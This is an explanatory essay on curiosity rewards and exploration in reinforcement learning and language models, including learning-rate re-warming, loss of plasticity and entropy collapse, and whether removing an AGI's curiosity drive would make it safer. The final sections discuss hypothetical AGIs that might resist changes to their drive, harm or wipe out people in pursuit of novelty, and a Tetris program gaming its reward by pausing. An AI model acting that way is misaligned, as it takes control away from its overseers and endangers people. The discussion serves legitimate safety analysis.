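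Economists have studied this problem since the 1990s. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) analyses players who choose between a safe option and a risky one and can learn from each other's results. In the symmetric solution, adding players never leads each player to experiment more and sometimes leads them to experiment less. Players also free-ride on any information from outside the group. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) considers players who can see what the others try but not the results. A player may then keep experimenting to suggest that earlier trials succeeded, hoping that another player will take over the experimenting. Copies that earned separate rewards and kept their results private could have the same incentive.

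Programmers can remove the incentive by rewarding every copy for the fleet's total. Each copy then expects a trial to add 50 points and use up 20. But if all the copies have the same weights and information, they will all reach the same decision and may all make the same trial, using up 2,000 points, unless something makes them behave differently.

### Posterior sampling

One solution is posterior sampling, in which each copy draws one possible version of the world at random, with more likely versions drawn more often, and acts as though it were true. Suppose a familiar lever gives a reward 60% of the time, and the fleet considers every reward probability from 0 to 1 equally likely for an unknown lever. The unknown lever has a 40% chance of being better, so about 40 copies in 100 will pull it. If it then gives a reward on 4 of its first 10 pulls, that chance falls to about 10%, and so does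 the share of copies that choose it. Exploration winds down as the evidence comes in, without a curiosity reward or a schedule.

Posterior sampling works even if no copy values information. Gwern describes the copies as "zealous closed-minded fanatics", each committed to one model of the universe until it succeeds or perishes, after which the master model learns from the result. He calls posterior sampling an optimal way for a population to explore, but that is too strong, because the method adjusts to what is known and ignores how much time is left. If every copy had one pull left, 40 of them would still choose the lever with an average payout of 50% over the one that pays 60%, although nobody could use what they learned.

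How the copies explore also matters. *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, 2018) simulated teams of agents that shared all their data. In one simulation, the agents started near the middle of a line of 100 points. One end gave a large reward, the other gave an equally large penalty, and each step in between carried a small penalty. No agent knew which end was which, but as soon as one reached either end, the whole team learned the answer. Agents that drew a new belief at every step kept changing direction and rarely reached either end, and adding more of them did not help.

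Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's solution, seed sampling, gives each agent a random seed that it keeps throughout. Each agent's belief depends on its seed and on everything the team has found so far. About half the agents in the line therefore set off to the left and half to the right, and those on the wrong side turn round when they learn of the team's findings. Gwern's fanatics would not turn round, so they would waste much of what the others had learned.

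In another simulation, agents had to choose one of ten routes, whose rewards they could see only at the end. Some teams optimistically judged each route by the best reward it could plausibly bring, which works much like a bonus for uncertainty. Because these agents all had the same information, they all headed for the most uncertain route. Such teams needed 100,000 agents to match the average result of 100 agents with seeds. A fleet whose copies all have the same knowledge and the same curiosity weight, β, could waste its effort in the same way.

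The advantage was smaller in a harder problem, where 10,000 agents searched a network for the most rewarding ten-step path. Optimistic teams missed out on 49.9% more reward than teams that used seed sampling, and teams that kept redrawing their beliefs missed out on 191% more. In *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), seed sampling also did best at balancing a pole on a moving cart, reaching a high score within 20 seconds of learning.

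These are small problems. *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also points out that seed sampling assumes every agent faces an identical environment. The theory in *Concurrent Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (2025) makes the same assumption. Household robots would work in different kitchens, so what one robot discovers might not suit another.

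### Parallel tempering

Copies can also differ in temperature. Simulated annealing cools a single search over time. Parallel tempering, a method from physics dating from 1986, runs several copies of the search at once, each at its own fixed temperature. For the delivery van with 50 stops, a hot copy would try very different routes while a cold copy made small improvements to a good one.

From time to time the program proposes that two copies exchange routes. If copy i has temperature T_i and a route of length E_i, and copy j has temperature T_j and a route of length E_j, the program makes the exchange with probability

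min(1, exp[(1/T_i − 1/T_j)(E_i − E_j)])

Suppose the cold copy has a temperature of 1 and the hot one a temperature of 2. If the hot copy's route is 2 km shorter than the cold copy's, the exponent is (1 − 1/2) × 2 = 1, and they always swap. If the hot copy's route is 2 km longer, the exponent is −1, and they swap about 37% of the time. If it is 10 km longer, they swap less than 1% of the time. Good routes therefore tend to move towards the cold copies, which refine them, while the hot copies keep looking elsewhere.

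A search that has cooled completely can no longer escape from a local optimum, but in parallel tempering a cold copy can receive a new route at any time. The programmer doesn't have to decide when to cool the search, but does have to choose a range of temperatures, with neighbouring ones close enough for swaps to happen fairly often. Earl and Deem, in *Parallel Tempering*, review studies that put the ideal acceptance rate for proposed swaps at about 20% to 23%. Ten copies need about ten times as much computing as one, but Earl and Deem report that in physicists' simulations the search usually improves by more than enough to justify this. *Population annealing* (2015) describes parallel tempering as the state of the art for simulating spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet. *Effective stiffness and formation of secondary structures in a protein-like model* (2016) uses it to study how chains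 of molecules fold.

If programmers ran an AGI on this pattern, its exploration would never end, because exploring would be the permanent job of some copies, as scouting is for some bees. A human family is a little like this because it usually has both children and adults, but unlike the hot copies, the children grow up.

### Never Give Up

A reward for finding things out is different from temperature. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) varied the weight on this curiosity reward, β, across the copies of a system that learned to play Atari video games. A single neural network learned 32 ways of playing, with β ranging from 0 to 0.3. The system's 256 actors, copies that played separate games at the same time, sent their experience to a common store. Each actor kept the same β throughout.

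The curiosity reward came from comparing the current scene with a memory of what the actor had already seen in that game. The memory was empty at the start of each game, so places the actor had visited thousands of times earned the reward again. A second measure of novelty, which faded over the whole of training, could increase the reward but not remove it. As a result, the system could go back to familiar places it had not fully explored, and the curiosity reward never faded by itself.

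The results allow a test of another of Gwern's claims, that simple random exploration works surprisingly well for systems that share experience. The usual method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action a small fraction of the time and otherwise picks the action that looks best. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared their system with a version of an earlier system, R2D2, that also had 256 actors but no curiosity reward.

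| Game | Human benchmark | R2D2, no curiosity reward | Curious, one setting (β = 0.3) | Curious, 32 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pitfall!* | 6,500 | −3.5 | 9,400 | 8,400 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,800 | 2,300 | 8,700 | 10,400 |
| *Private Eye* | 69,600 | 32,500 | 60,600 | 100,000 |
| *Pong* | 14.6 | 20.9 | −9.4 | 19.6 |
| *Beam Rider* | 16,900 | 111,100 | 114,600 | 68,700 |

Gwern's claim holds for most Atari games. Across all 57, the median score of this version of R2D2 was slightly higher than that of Never Give Up with 32 settings. But the claim fails for games where rewards are rare. In *Pitfall!*, the curious system crossed 14 rooms before it received its first reward, and R2D2 never got a positive score.

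More copies would not have helped much. If a reward requires one exact sequence of moves with four options at each, every ten extra moves make it about a million times harder to find by chance, so a million times as many copies would make up for only ten extra moves. A curiosity reward gives a system some reason to continue before it reaches the final reward.

Leaving curiosity on everywhere hurt performance in *Pong*. The system with one curious setting lost badly, while R2D2 and the system with 32 settings both beat the human benchmark. The designers could not easily turn the drive off, because it was part of what the network had learned to value. So they included a setting with no curiosity (β at 0) from the beginning, and used that setting when they tested the system. In many games the curious and incurious settings ended up playing almost identically, but in *Montezuma's Revenge* the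 most curious setting scored higher than the one with no curiosity.

### Agent57

Never Give Up gave every setting the same amount of practice, whether or not it was helping. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) instead gave each actor a controller that chose among the 32 settings before every game. The controller used a bandit algorithm that favoured settings that had recently brought high game scores. Each setting combined a curiosity weight with a discount factor between 0.99 and 0.9999, so the controller also chose how much later rewards counted.

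Agent57 was the first system to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. It passed the benchmark on 51 of them within 5 billion frames of play, but needed 78 billion for the last, *Skiing*, where the penalty for a missed gate comes only at the end of the run.

The controller's choices are the most direct evidence here about schedules for β. In *Gravitar*, *Crazy Climber*, *Beam Rider* and *Jamesbond*, a high curiosity weight worked best early in training and a lower one worked best later, as the analogy with human life would suggest. In *Hero*, a high weight remained best for almost all of training. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues show this for only a handful of games, but that is enough to rule out a single schedule for every game, since one based on *Gravitar* would have lowered β needlessly in *Hero*.

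The same researchers built a simple game in which the curiosity reward competes with the task. A player in an empty room earns a point for stepping on a coin, which also ends the game. The best strategy is to go straight to the coin when β is 0, but to avoid it and visit all the other squares when β is high. A single network had trouble learning both strategies, so the researchers gave Agent57 separate networks for the value of the task and the value of novelty.

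### Curiosity rewards since 2020

Agent57 had a direct successor, although Gwern remarks that systems with built-in drives, like Agent57, "seem to never go anywhere". Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, kept Agent57's family of curious and incurious settings but let every setting learn from the experience of all the others. Never Give Up had done slightly worse on hard games when its settings shared experience this way. With several other changes to keep learning stable, the new system beat the human benchmark on all 57 games after 390 million frames, about 200 times fewer than Agent57 needed.

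Never Give Up's central ingredient, a reward for novelty within an episode, was still in use in 2025, when *Beyond Noisy-TVs* listed such rewards as one of the main families of curiosity reward. But designers disagree about whether a curiosity bonus should last. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a permanent bonus can lead a system away from the best strategy for its task, so it should fade to zero once the system understands its surroundings. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) raises a more basic problem. It constructs one simple environment in which a system can earn the most from any of several standard curiosity rewards and still miss information that it could have gathered at no loss elsewhere.

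Language models are a better test of Gwern's view, because he cites GPT-4 as a system that does very well without a curiosity drive. These models start with a huge amount of human experience, yet researchers still add curiosity rewards when they train them further by reinforcement. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds one because a model's answers can become more alike as training goes on, so that a thousand attempts may contain only a few different ideas. Dai and colleagues raised scores in mathematics with a bonus for improbable answers. They also gave a single model several separate estimates of how well it was doing and rewarded it where the estimates disagreed.

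Rewarding a model for being unusual can also send it in useless directions. *Count Counts* (2025) rewards language models for unfamiliar reasoning steps but withholds the bonus from irrelevant material, such as code that the model writes for a mathematics problem but cannot run. It also limits the bonus to prevent aimless exploration.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) comes closest to dividing exploration among copies. The model writes several answers to the same request, and an optional bonus favours those whose internal representation differs from the rest. If nine drafts of a story begin with a storm and one begins with a wedding, the wedding would probably earn the larger bonus. Because the bonus depends on the other drafts, each storm earns little even if storms are new to the model.

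Gwern is partly right, since Agent57's complete design has not become the standard way to build capable systems. But the language-model work counts against his broader suggestion that human data and large numbers make curiosity rewards unnecessary. Curiosity rewards seem to be most useful where a system would otherwise keep repeating itself, and least useful where task rewards are frequent or the data already contains the answers.

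### Controlling a fleet

Even if programmers limit how much each copy explores, many copies together can explore more than the original system did. Suppose a single system explores on 1% of its steps early in training, and its programmers reduce this to 0.01% before release. If they then release 10,000 copies, the copies together take about one exploratory action per step, 100 times as many as the original system took early in training. If one exploratory action in a thousand causes serious damage, the copies will cause serious damage about once every thousand steps. Sharing the lesson with the other copies can prevent repeats, but not any damage they do before they receive it.

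Setting β to zero would not remove the problem. In the earlier example, copies that received the fleet's total reward had reason to try the new method once there were more than 40 of them. A company that went from 30 copies to 50 would therefore give them a new reason to explore without changing the reward function. Under posterior sampling, an inspector who examined the copies one at a time might find no curiosity in any of them, even while the fleet as a whole explored widely. A developer who wants to limit exploration therefore has to cap the fleet's total and decide which copies may explore and where.

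Copying also makes the decline in curiosity reversible. Programmers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of a system's weights at different stages of training. If they find that they lowered β too early, they can resume training from a curious checkpoint, though they lose whatever the system learned afterwards. Nobody can return a middle-aged adult to an earlier state this way. But anyone else who obtains the checkpoint can restore the curious version too. In a system like Never Give Up, they would not even need an old checkpoint, because the finished network still contains all 32 settings and they can select a curious one by changing a single input. To remove the drive permanently, developers would have to delete or secure the early checkpoints and release a network that had never learned the curious settings or had reliably lost them.

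The same checkpoints would let programmers compare different times for switching the drive off. They could make five copies of one system, set β to zero immediately in the first and at later stages in three others, and leave the fifth alone. Psychologists cannot raise five versions of one child that differ only in when curiosity declines. The programmers would need to repeat each version several times to allow for chance. They would also need to test many kinds of task, because a comparison based on *Gravitar* alone would have given the wrong answer for *Hero*. The tests could be dangerous if the copies were already highly capable.

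## What changes when a learner keeps being retrained?

Developers can return a system to an earlier stage of its training by loading a saved checkpoint, but more often they train the finished system again on something new. In people, exploration falls steeply once, in childhood, and researchers suspect at most a partial rise in adolescence. In a trained system, exploration can be lowered and raised again as many times as its developers will pay for, and some language models have already been through several rounds.

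### Continual learning

Developers train a language model in large batches before its release and then freeze its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling the model it did a good job has no effect on the weights. This has an advantage, because a model that learned from every conversation would also learn from people trying to make it racist.

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to learn continually, with its weights changing for as long as it runs. His example is a system that believes demand curves usually slope downwards and then learns that many studies find no job losses from a minimum wage. A brain works out a subtler view that fits both and then builds on it, using the same process at school and at work. A language model needs two mechanisms. Training changes its weights, but after release it can hold a new idea only in its activations, the temporary signals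 inside the network while it processes a text. Byrnes counts having a single mechanism in favour of continual learning, because engineers would have to solve the central problem of AGI only once.

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes explains why he doesn't think longer notes would be enough. Suppose developers removed all linear algebra from a model's training data, then gave the finished model a linear algebra textbook to consult. Byrnes predicts that it would fail at hard problems the book did not answer directly. Nobody can follow a sentence about eigenvectors without first understanding matrices, and the model would read every sentence with the same weights. A person might need weeks or months with the book, but studying the early chapters would change her brain so that she could understand the later ones.

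One commenter replied that a model could write explanations for itself, each building on the last. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues more broadly that text in the model's context, plus a good memory system, can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Updating the weights of a running model usually makes it forget what it knew. Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra test.

The disagreement matters for β, the coefficient on the curiosity reward, because a reward shapes a system by changing its weights. Once the weights are frozen, a curiosity reward can no longer change the system, and any taste for novelty acquired in training stays as it was. If frozen weights and good notes are enough, the system's equivalent of childhood ends when training ends, and programmers have to settle β before then.

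Byrnes treats a training run as the counterpart of an animal's lifetime, and the run continues while the system works, so training has no final day. He still expects most of the cost to come early, because copies of a trained system would need only some training on the job. But a brain-like AGI would never finish its education, so the programmers would be lowering β while it still had a lot to learn.

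A lower β would also take time to have its full effect. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes notes that the value function starts out random and keeps changing as the AGI learns. Suppose a system has learned to expect 3 points from opening an unfamiliar door, all from the curiosity reward. The programmers then set β to zero, so opening such a door earns nothing. If each door moves the estimate a tenth of the way to zero, the system still expects about 0.4 points after 20 doors. If the programmers had already slowed learning so that each door moved the estimate only a thousandth of the way, the system would still expect about 2.9 points. Programmers who slow a system's learning before they turn off its curiosity reward could leave much of the old motivation in place.

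### Re-warming the learning rate

Developers usually raise a network's learning rate from zero to a peak at the start of training, then lower it gradually, often to a tenth of the peak. Large early changes to the weights let training explore a wide range of solutions, and smaller later changes let the network settle on one, much as cooling does in simulated annealing.

A network with a low learning rate can take only small steps, so it adapts slowly to new data. One simple policy is to lower the rate a little further in each round of training, which limits how much the network forgets. This is also the policy most like the human pattern, in which curiosity declines only once. But after enough rounds the network would hardly learn anything. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) proposed raising the rate again, which it called re-warming.

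*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) tested re-warming on a model with 405 million weights. The researchers first trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly English text, lowering the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003. They then trained copies of it on 200 billion tokens of German. Some copies kept the low rate, some returned to the high rate and stayed there, and others returned to a high rate and then lowered it again. The copy at the low rate forgot the least English but learned the least German. Those whose rate rose and fell again learned German best, and a higher peak rate led them to learn more German and forget more English.

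The researchers measured both with the loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token. A loss of 2.17 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 9 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.56 corresponds to about 35. To reduce forgetting, they tried replay, mixing some of the old text with the new. The total amount of training stayed the same, so every replayed English token replaced a German one.

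| Training | Loss on the old English text | Loss on German |
|---|---|---|
| English, then German with no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| English, then German with 1% replay | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| English, then German with 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| English, then German with 50% replay | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Both from the start, in a new model | 2.26 | 1.25 |

When a model trained on English was then trained on German, re-warming its learning rate without replay made it lose much of its English. With 25% replay, meaning that a quarter of the new training data was old English text, it kept most of its English and its German was only slightly worse. Averaged over the two languages, the model with replay did as well as a new one trained on everything. The update took 200 billion tokens and the new model took 500 billion, so a developer who already had the English model would need 60% less training. In a milder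 test, which moved from one English collection to another, a model with 10 billion weights came almost as close to matching full retraining with only 5% replay.

An adult who learns German doesn't usually lose her English. Transformer credits the hippocampus, which helps people take in new information without overwriting the old, and says that language models have no equivalent. Developers who raise a model's learning rate again to retrain it therefore have to protect its knowledge by other means. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports that they still often combine this re-warming with replay, which mixes earlier training data in with the new.

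Some developers avoid re-warming, or raising the learning rate again, by keeping a copy of the model from before the rate was lowered. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest holding the rate constant at a fairly high level across successive datasets and lowering it quickly only when somebody needs a finished model. They point out that DeepSeek did something similar when it trained a coding model on a further 6 trillion tokens, starting from a checkpoint saved before the rate had fallen. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) recommends such checkpoints for smaller updates too. According to *Anytime Pretraining* (2026), schedules that avoid re-warming consistently do better in continual training than schedules that repeatedly lower and raise the rate.

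Cooling may be a mistake even in the first round of training. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, either lowering the learning rate in the usual ways or holding it constant after the initial rise. They then fine-tuned every model on examples of good answers to instructions. Before fine-tuning, the larger model trained at a constant rate scored 0.8 points below the best cooled model on standard tests. After fine-tuning, it scored 1.1 points above the best cooled model on tests of knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. For the smaller model, the advantage after fine-tuning was only 0.3 points.

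Yano and colleagues think cooling leaves a model in a narrow valley, where a small change to the weights makes its predictions much worse. A model trained at a constant rate ends up on flatter ground, where the same change does less harm. The gains are modest, but they suggest that the best schedule may depend on whether the system will have to learn more later.

### Loss of plasticity

A high learning rate does little for a network that can no longer make good use of it. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) showed that ordinary training can gradually destroy a network's ability to learn. The researchers trained one network on thousands of tasks in succession, each requiring it to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs. The tasks did not get harder, so a network that kept its ability to learn should have learned the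 last as well as the first. In an early version of the paper, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model.

The same thing happened in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk while the researchers changed the friction of the floor from time to time. With a standard algorithm, it walked well at first but much worse later.

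More and more of the networks' units had stopped responding to anything, the weights had grown large and the remaining units had become less varied. The researchers fixed this with a method they call continual backpropagation, which tracks how much each unit contributes and every so often resets a tiny fraction of the least useful ones to small random weights, like those of a new network. With these resets, the network kept learning new photograph tasks well. Human brains also prune connections that they seldom use, but continual backpropagation replaces each unit it removes, so some of the network's units are always new.

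The experiment shows that not every decline is a beneficial adaptation. Nobody designed the network to learn less with age, and it gained nothing from doing so, but someone who saw only its falling scores might have concluded that it was maturing.

Other researchers have since looked for similar problems in language models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and avoiding harmful answers. Stronger decay than the usual 0.1 generally led to better results after fine-tuning, even where it made the model worse beforehand. Among the models trained longest, a decay of 0.1 gave the best predictions before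 fine-tuning, but 0.3 gave the best average score on reasoning tasks afterwards.

Han and colleagues measured plasticity by the score after fine-tuning, which also depends on what a model had already learned. They fine-tuned each model only once per task, so the results don't show whether a language model would lose its ability to learn over thousands of tasks, as the photograph network did. But they show that developers who choose the model with the best current score may be choosing one that learns less well later.

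Researchers have also tried resetting language models. *FIRE* (2026) describes a reinitialization method meant to keep a network's old knowledge while making room for new knowledge. In the paper's test on language models, the learning rate also returned to its original peak at the start of the second round of training.

### Entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning can make a model's choices less random without anyone planning it. In a typical setup, a language model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Researchers measure this randomness as entropy. If a model uses four methods equally often, the entropy of its choice is 2 bits. If it uses one method 97% of the time and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Researchers call a drop to nearly zero early in training "entropy collapse".

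Collapse can be hard to reverse because a model learns only from the answers it writes. If a model writes eight answers to each problem and uses method B in 10% of its answers, it tries B at least once on 57% of problems. If training reduces B's share to 0.1%, the model tries B on less than 1% of problems. B may be the only method that works on harder problems, but the model will rarely try it and so will rarely have a chance to learn this.

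Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found this pattern in models from several families. When they did nothing to prevent it, about three quarters of both the fall in entropy and the improvement in scores came in the first twelfth of training. They fitted a simple curve to the results:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

Here R is the model's score, H is its entropy, and a and b depend on the model and the data. With invented values of 10 for a and 60 for b, a model scores about 33 when its entropy is 1 and about 44 when it is 0.5. On this account, the model improves its score by becoming less random, so it can't improve any further once its entropy reaches zero and its score reaches 50.

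An ordinary safety limit in the training algorithm can be part of the cause. Many algorithms stop a single update from multiplying a word's probability by more than about 1.2. A word with a probability of 90% can rise to 100%, but a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised the upper limit to 1.28 so that unlikely words could gain probability faster. Entropy stayed higher, and the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 36 to 38.

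Curiosity bonuses, like the one Dai and colleagues gave for improbable answers, are another remedy. Developers add them, with a weight like β, when they notice that a system is exploring too little or expect that it will.

Low entropy can be good, since a model that has found the right way to add fractions should use it every time. That is one reason to lower the weight on a curiosity bonus during a run, as Dai and colleagues typically do. But a developer who begins another run on different problems can start the bonus high again. Over several runs, the weight would fall and be reset repeatedly, unlike the human pattern of one steep fall and a long plateau.

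### The incentive to reheat

Nobody planned the decline in exploration (loss of entropy) that Cui and colleagues reported, or the decline in learning (loss of plasticity) that Dohare and colleagues reported. Developers do plan the fall in the learning rate, but they often undo it when they have new data, despite real drawbacks. With 25% replay, for example, they use a quarter of a training run on text that the model has already seen.

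Companies would therefore have a strong commercial incentive to abandon a policy of annealing only once. Suppose a company sets β to zero and promises never to raise it, and two years later its system learns a new field slowly. If a competitor has raised β again in its own system and now leads in that field, the company will be under pressure to break its promise. Byrnes describes similar pressure in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, where he asks whether a firm that kept pausing its AGI to inspect its changing desires would lose to a more careless firm that let its own run at full speed.

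But none of these experiments removed a curiosity drive from an AGI or anything close to one. Ibrahim, Yano and Han and their colleagues trained models to predict text or imitate answers, with no curiosity reward. The studies that added curiosity bonuses to language models started with systems that had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and mostly tested them on problems whose answers a program could check. Those studies can show that a bonus helps a narrow training run, but not what a capable system would lose without one.

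A need for one kind of reheating also doesn't imply a need for the others. A developer could re-warm the learning rate and reset idle units while keeping β at zero. That might be enough for a model trained on a collection of German text, because the developers choose the text and the model doesn't need to explore. An AGI, however, would choose many of its own experiences. It could have a high learning rate and perfect plasticity and still learn nothing about contract law if it never chose to read about it. The case for raising β again depends on whether the AGI would seek out such material without the increase.

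### Could instrumental curiosity take over?

Byrnes would presumably say that instrumental curiosity isn't tied to any one subject, so a competent AGI with a legal problem should investigate the law to solve it.

The value of exploring varies between subjects, however, and the system's estimate comes from the subjects it already knows. Suppose that the system loses 1 point each time it tries an unfamiliar approach and gains 10 if the approach succeeds. In chemistry, it has found that 1 approach in 20 succeeds, so it loses half a point per trial on average. In law, 1 in 5 would succeed, so it would gain a point per trial on average. If the system applies its chemistry estimate to law, it will try nothing new there and never discover its mistake. A curiosity reward of 1 point per trial would be enough to get it started, and it would then learn from its own results that exploring law is worthwhile.

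A very capable system should do better than this. It could recognize that law might not resemble chemistry, read what lawyers have written about their work, or ask somebody. Its programmers could also tell it to spend a week studying cases and reward it for doing so, which would solve the problem without a general taste for novelty. The difficulty remains mainly in fields that nobody has explored, where the system has no textbook or expert to consult. An AGI could be especially valuable in those fields.

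A typical training run scores each of a language model's answers separately. A model that tries an unusual method on one problem gets no credit if the attempt helps it with later ones, so it has no instrumental reason to experiment, even though the training process needs variety. Training can therefore narrow a model's choices even when the model has read a great deal about the value of trying new approaches, and this entropy collapse doesn't necessarily count against Byrnes. An AGI whose rewards covered a whole project would get credit for an attempt that helped later in the project.

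Loss of plasticity is a bigger problem for him. A system may understand why it should study law but have a network that can no longer learn it. Neither kind of curiosity would help with that, and an experiment on β that ignored it could mistake lost plasticity for a lack of curiosity.

A good test would extend the comparison of copies that differ only in when their programmers switch off the drive. Once all the copies were competent in one group of subjects, the researchers would move them to another in which rewards are rare and past experience is a poor guide. One copy would keep its old β, one would stay at zero, and one would go from zero back to a high value when the new subject began. All would have the same learning rate and the same resetting of idle units. If the copy at zero matched the others across many such subjects, the result would strongly support Byrnes. If it kept up in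 familiar subjects but fell behind wherever early rewards were scarce, reheating would have an advantage.

The researchers would also need to check what kind of curiosity the system had. As in the horizon task, they could vary how long the system could use what it learned. A system that explores for instrumental reasons should explore more when it has a thousand similar cases ahead of it than when it has one. They could also offer it surprising facts that were clearly irrelevant to its work, but require it to give up a little task reward to see them. A system with only instrumental curiosity should decline, unless its value function still assigned value to novelty.

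The linear algebra test could serve the same purpose with a small change. Byrnes designed it to show the limits of frozen weights. The researchers could instead let the weights change and give the system textbooks and a problem that requires the missing subject. They could then see whether it works through the books with β at zero. Textbooks contain the results of other people's exploring, though, so a harder version would leave them out and let the system discover the subject for itself.

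If reheating did prove necessary, developers could raise β in a separate copy instead of in the working system. They could let the copy explore the new subject in a simulation, then train the working system on what the copy found, much as the incurious setting in Kapturowski and colleagues' system learned from the curious ones. But this would require a simulation good enough to learn from, and developers may not know how to build one for a subject that nobody has explored.

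## Would switching off the curiosity drive make an AGI safer?

Byrnes wants programmers to remove the curiosity drive mainly because he thinks it is dangerous, but it's hard to say how much of the danger would disappear with the drive. An AGI could still seek information for other reasons, and it might keep valuing surprises long after they stopped bringing it any reward. A capable enough AGI might also try to prevent the change.

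### How a curiosity drive could do harm

*The technical alignment problem* describes a hypothetical AGI that becomes curious about patterns in the digits of π, wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with supercomputers to calculate more digits. The system could do this without disliking people if it valued new digits more than the people whose land and electricity it was using. Curiosity about a maze fades once the system can predict what is round each corner, but there are always more digits of π to calculate.

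A curiosity drive that was harmless in training could become dangerous without any change in its weight, β. To take an extreme example with invented numbers, suppose each new finding earns 0.01 points and a good solar cell earns 100. A weak system that can make 50 findings a day gets half a point from them, so it works on the solar cell. A system that could take over a data centre might make a million findings a day, worth 10,000 points. Programmers could cap the curiosity reward, as Dai and colleagues did with their language models. The cap would stop curiosity from outweighing the task, but the system might still collect the capped amount by doing harm that its task reward doesn't penalise.

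In an online discussion with Byrnes, another participant argued that an AI rescuing someone from a burning house should be curious enough to consider every possible way of doing it. Byrnes replied that this concerned whether the AI would succeed, while he was asking whether it would try to rescue the person at all. He did not want an AI that felt torn between rescuing him and finding out how people behave when they are on fire.

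Byrnes treats the drive as a problem of outer alignment, which is the match between what designers intend and what the reward function rewards. Most outer alignment failures are mistakes, as when a program learned to survive forever at Tetris by pausing the game, which its designers had not foreseen. But with a curiosity drive, programmers knowingly reward something they don't ultimately want, because they think the system can't get started without it. Byrnes considers this less serious than other parts of the alignment problem because there is at least a plan for dealing with it.

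He also expects that removing the curiosity drive would make a mature AGI more capable. He has sometimes read an extremely boring book because it would help him do something he cared about, while his curiosity pulled him towards almost anything else. An AGI without the drive wouldn't be distracted like this. The Atari results support this in *Pong*, where constant curiosity ruined the system's play, but not in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the most curious setting scored higher than the one with no curiosity.

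### Would a curious AI want to keep people around?

Some people have hoped that curiosity would make an AI safer. A common argument is that a curious AI would keep people around because there is so much to learn about them. Elon Musk presented a curious AI as a safety measure when he launched the AI company xAI in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) disputes that plan.

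Soares answers in a footnote to *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that keeping people around is not the most efficient way to satisfy curiosity. He later wrote a book about superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the book's website, similarly argues that an AI that valued truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

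This argument assumes an AI powerful enough to choose what to do with the world's resources, so it doesn't show that a weaker one would be dangerous. But even a weaker AI could harm people because it found them interesting, as in the burning house example, just as biologists sometimes harm the frogs they study.

### Three things called curiosity

Soares thinks people who expect AIs to be curious often confuse three meanings of curiosity. Curiosity can be an enjoyable part of life that people value for its own sake. It can also be a drive that evolution gave us because it led our ancestors to behave in useful ways. Or it can be the useful behaviour itself, such as noticing a surprise and concentrating on it until one can explain it.

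An AI that achieves difficult things will need to behave curiously, but Soares argues that it won't necessarily value curiosity as people do. He compares this with survival. A robot that has to fetch coffee should avoid trucks, since a wrecked robot can't fetch anything, and it can work this out without fearing death. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, on the book's website, likewise rejects the idea that a sufficiently intelligent AI would inevitably value novelty and variety.

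The post *maximal curiousity is not useful* gives a human example of the difference. Most people want to know the truth because it helps them make useful predictions, but a child who loves dinosaurs wants to know about them whether or not the knowledge is useful.

Byrnes's plan works only if the useful behaviour survives after programmers remove the drive. In a comment on Soares's post, Gwern describes what success might look like. A system that had learned to adapt as efficiently as possible might seem curious to a naive observer without valuing information for its own sake. It would stop investigating as soon as the answer could no longer affect its reward, even if the observer expected it to continue.

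### Objections to removing the drive

In another comment on Soares's post, a reader asks how an AI is supposed to reach that point. The reader accepts that a superintelligent system could produce curious behaviour by planning, but expects powerful minds to have curiosity drives by default, because the drives let a system improve through free play when it has few other rewards. On this view, developers would need considerable effort to build a powerful AI without one.

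Byrnes agrees about the early part of training, so the objection counts against leaving the drive out but not against removing it later. The participant who raised the burning house made a stronger objection, which is that an AI without curiosity might fail to update its plan when the situation changes, for example by overlooking a fire hose.

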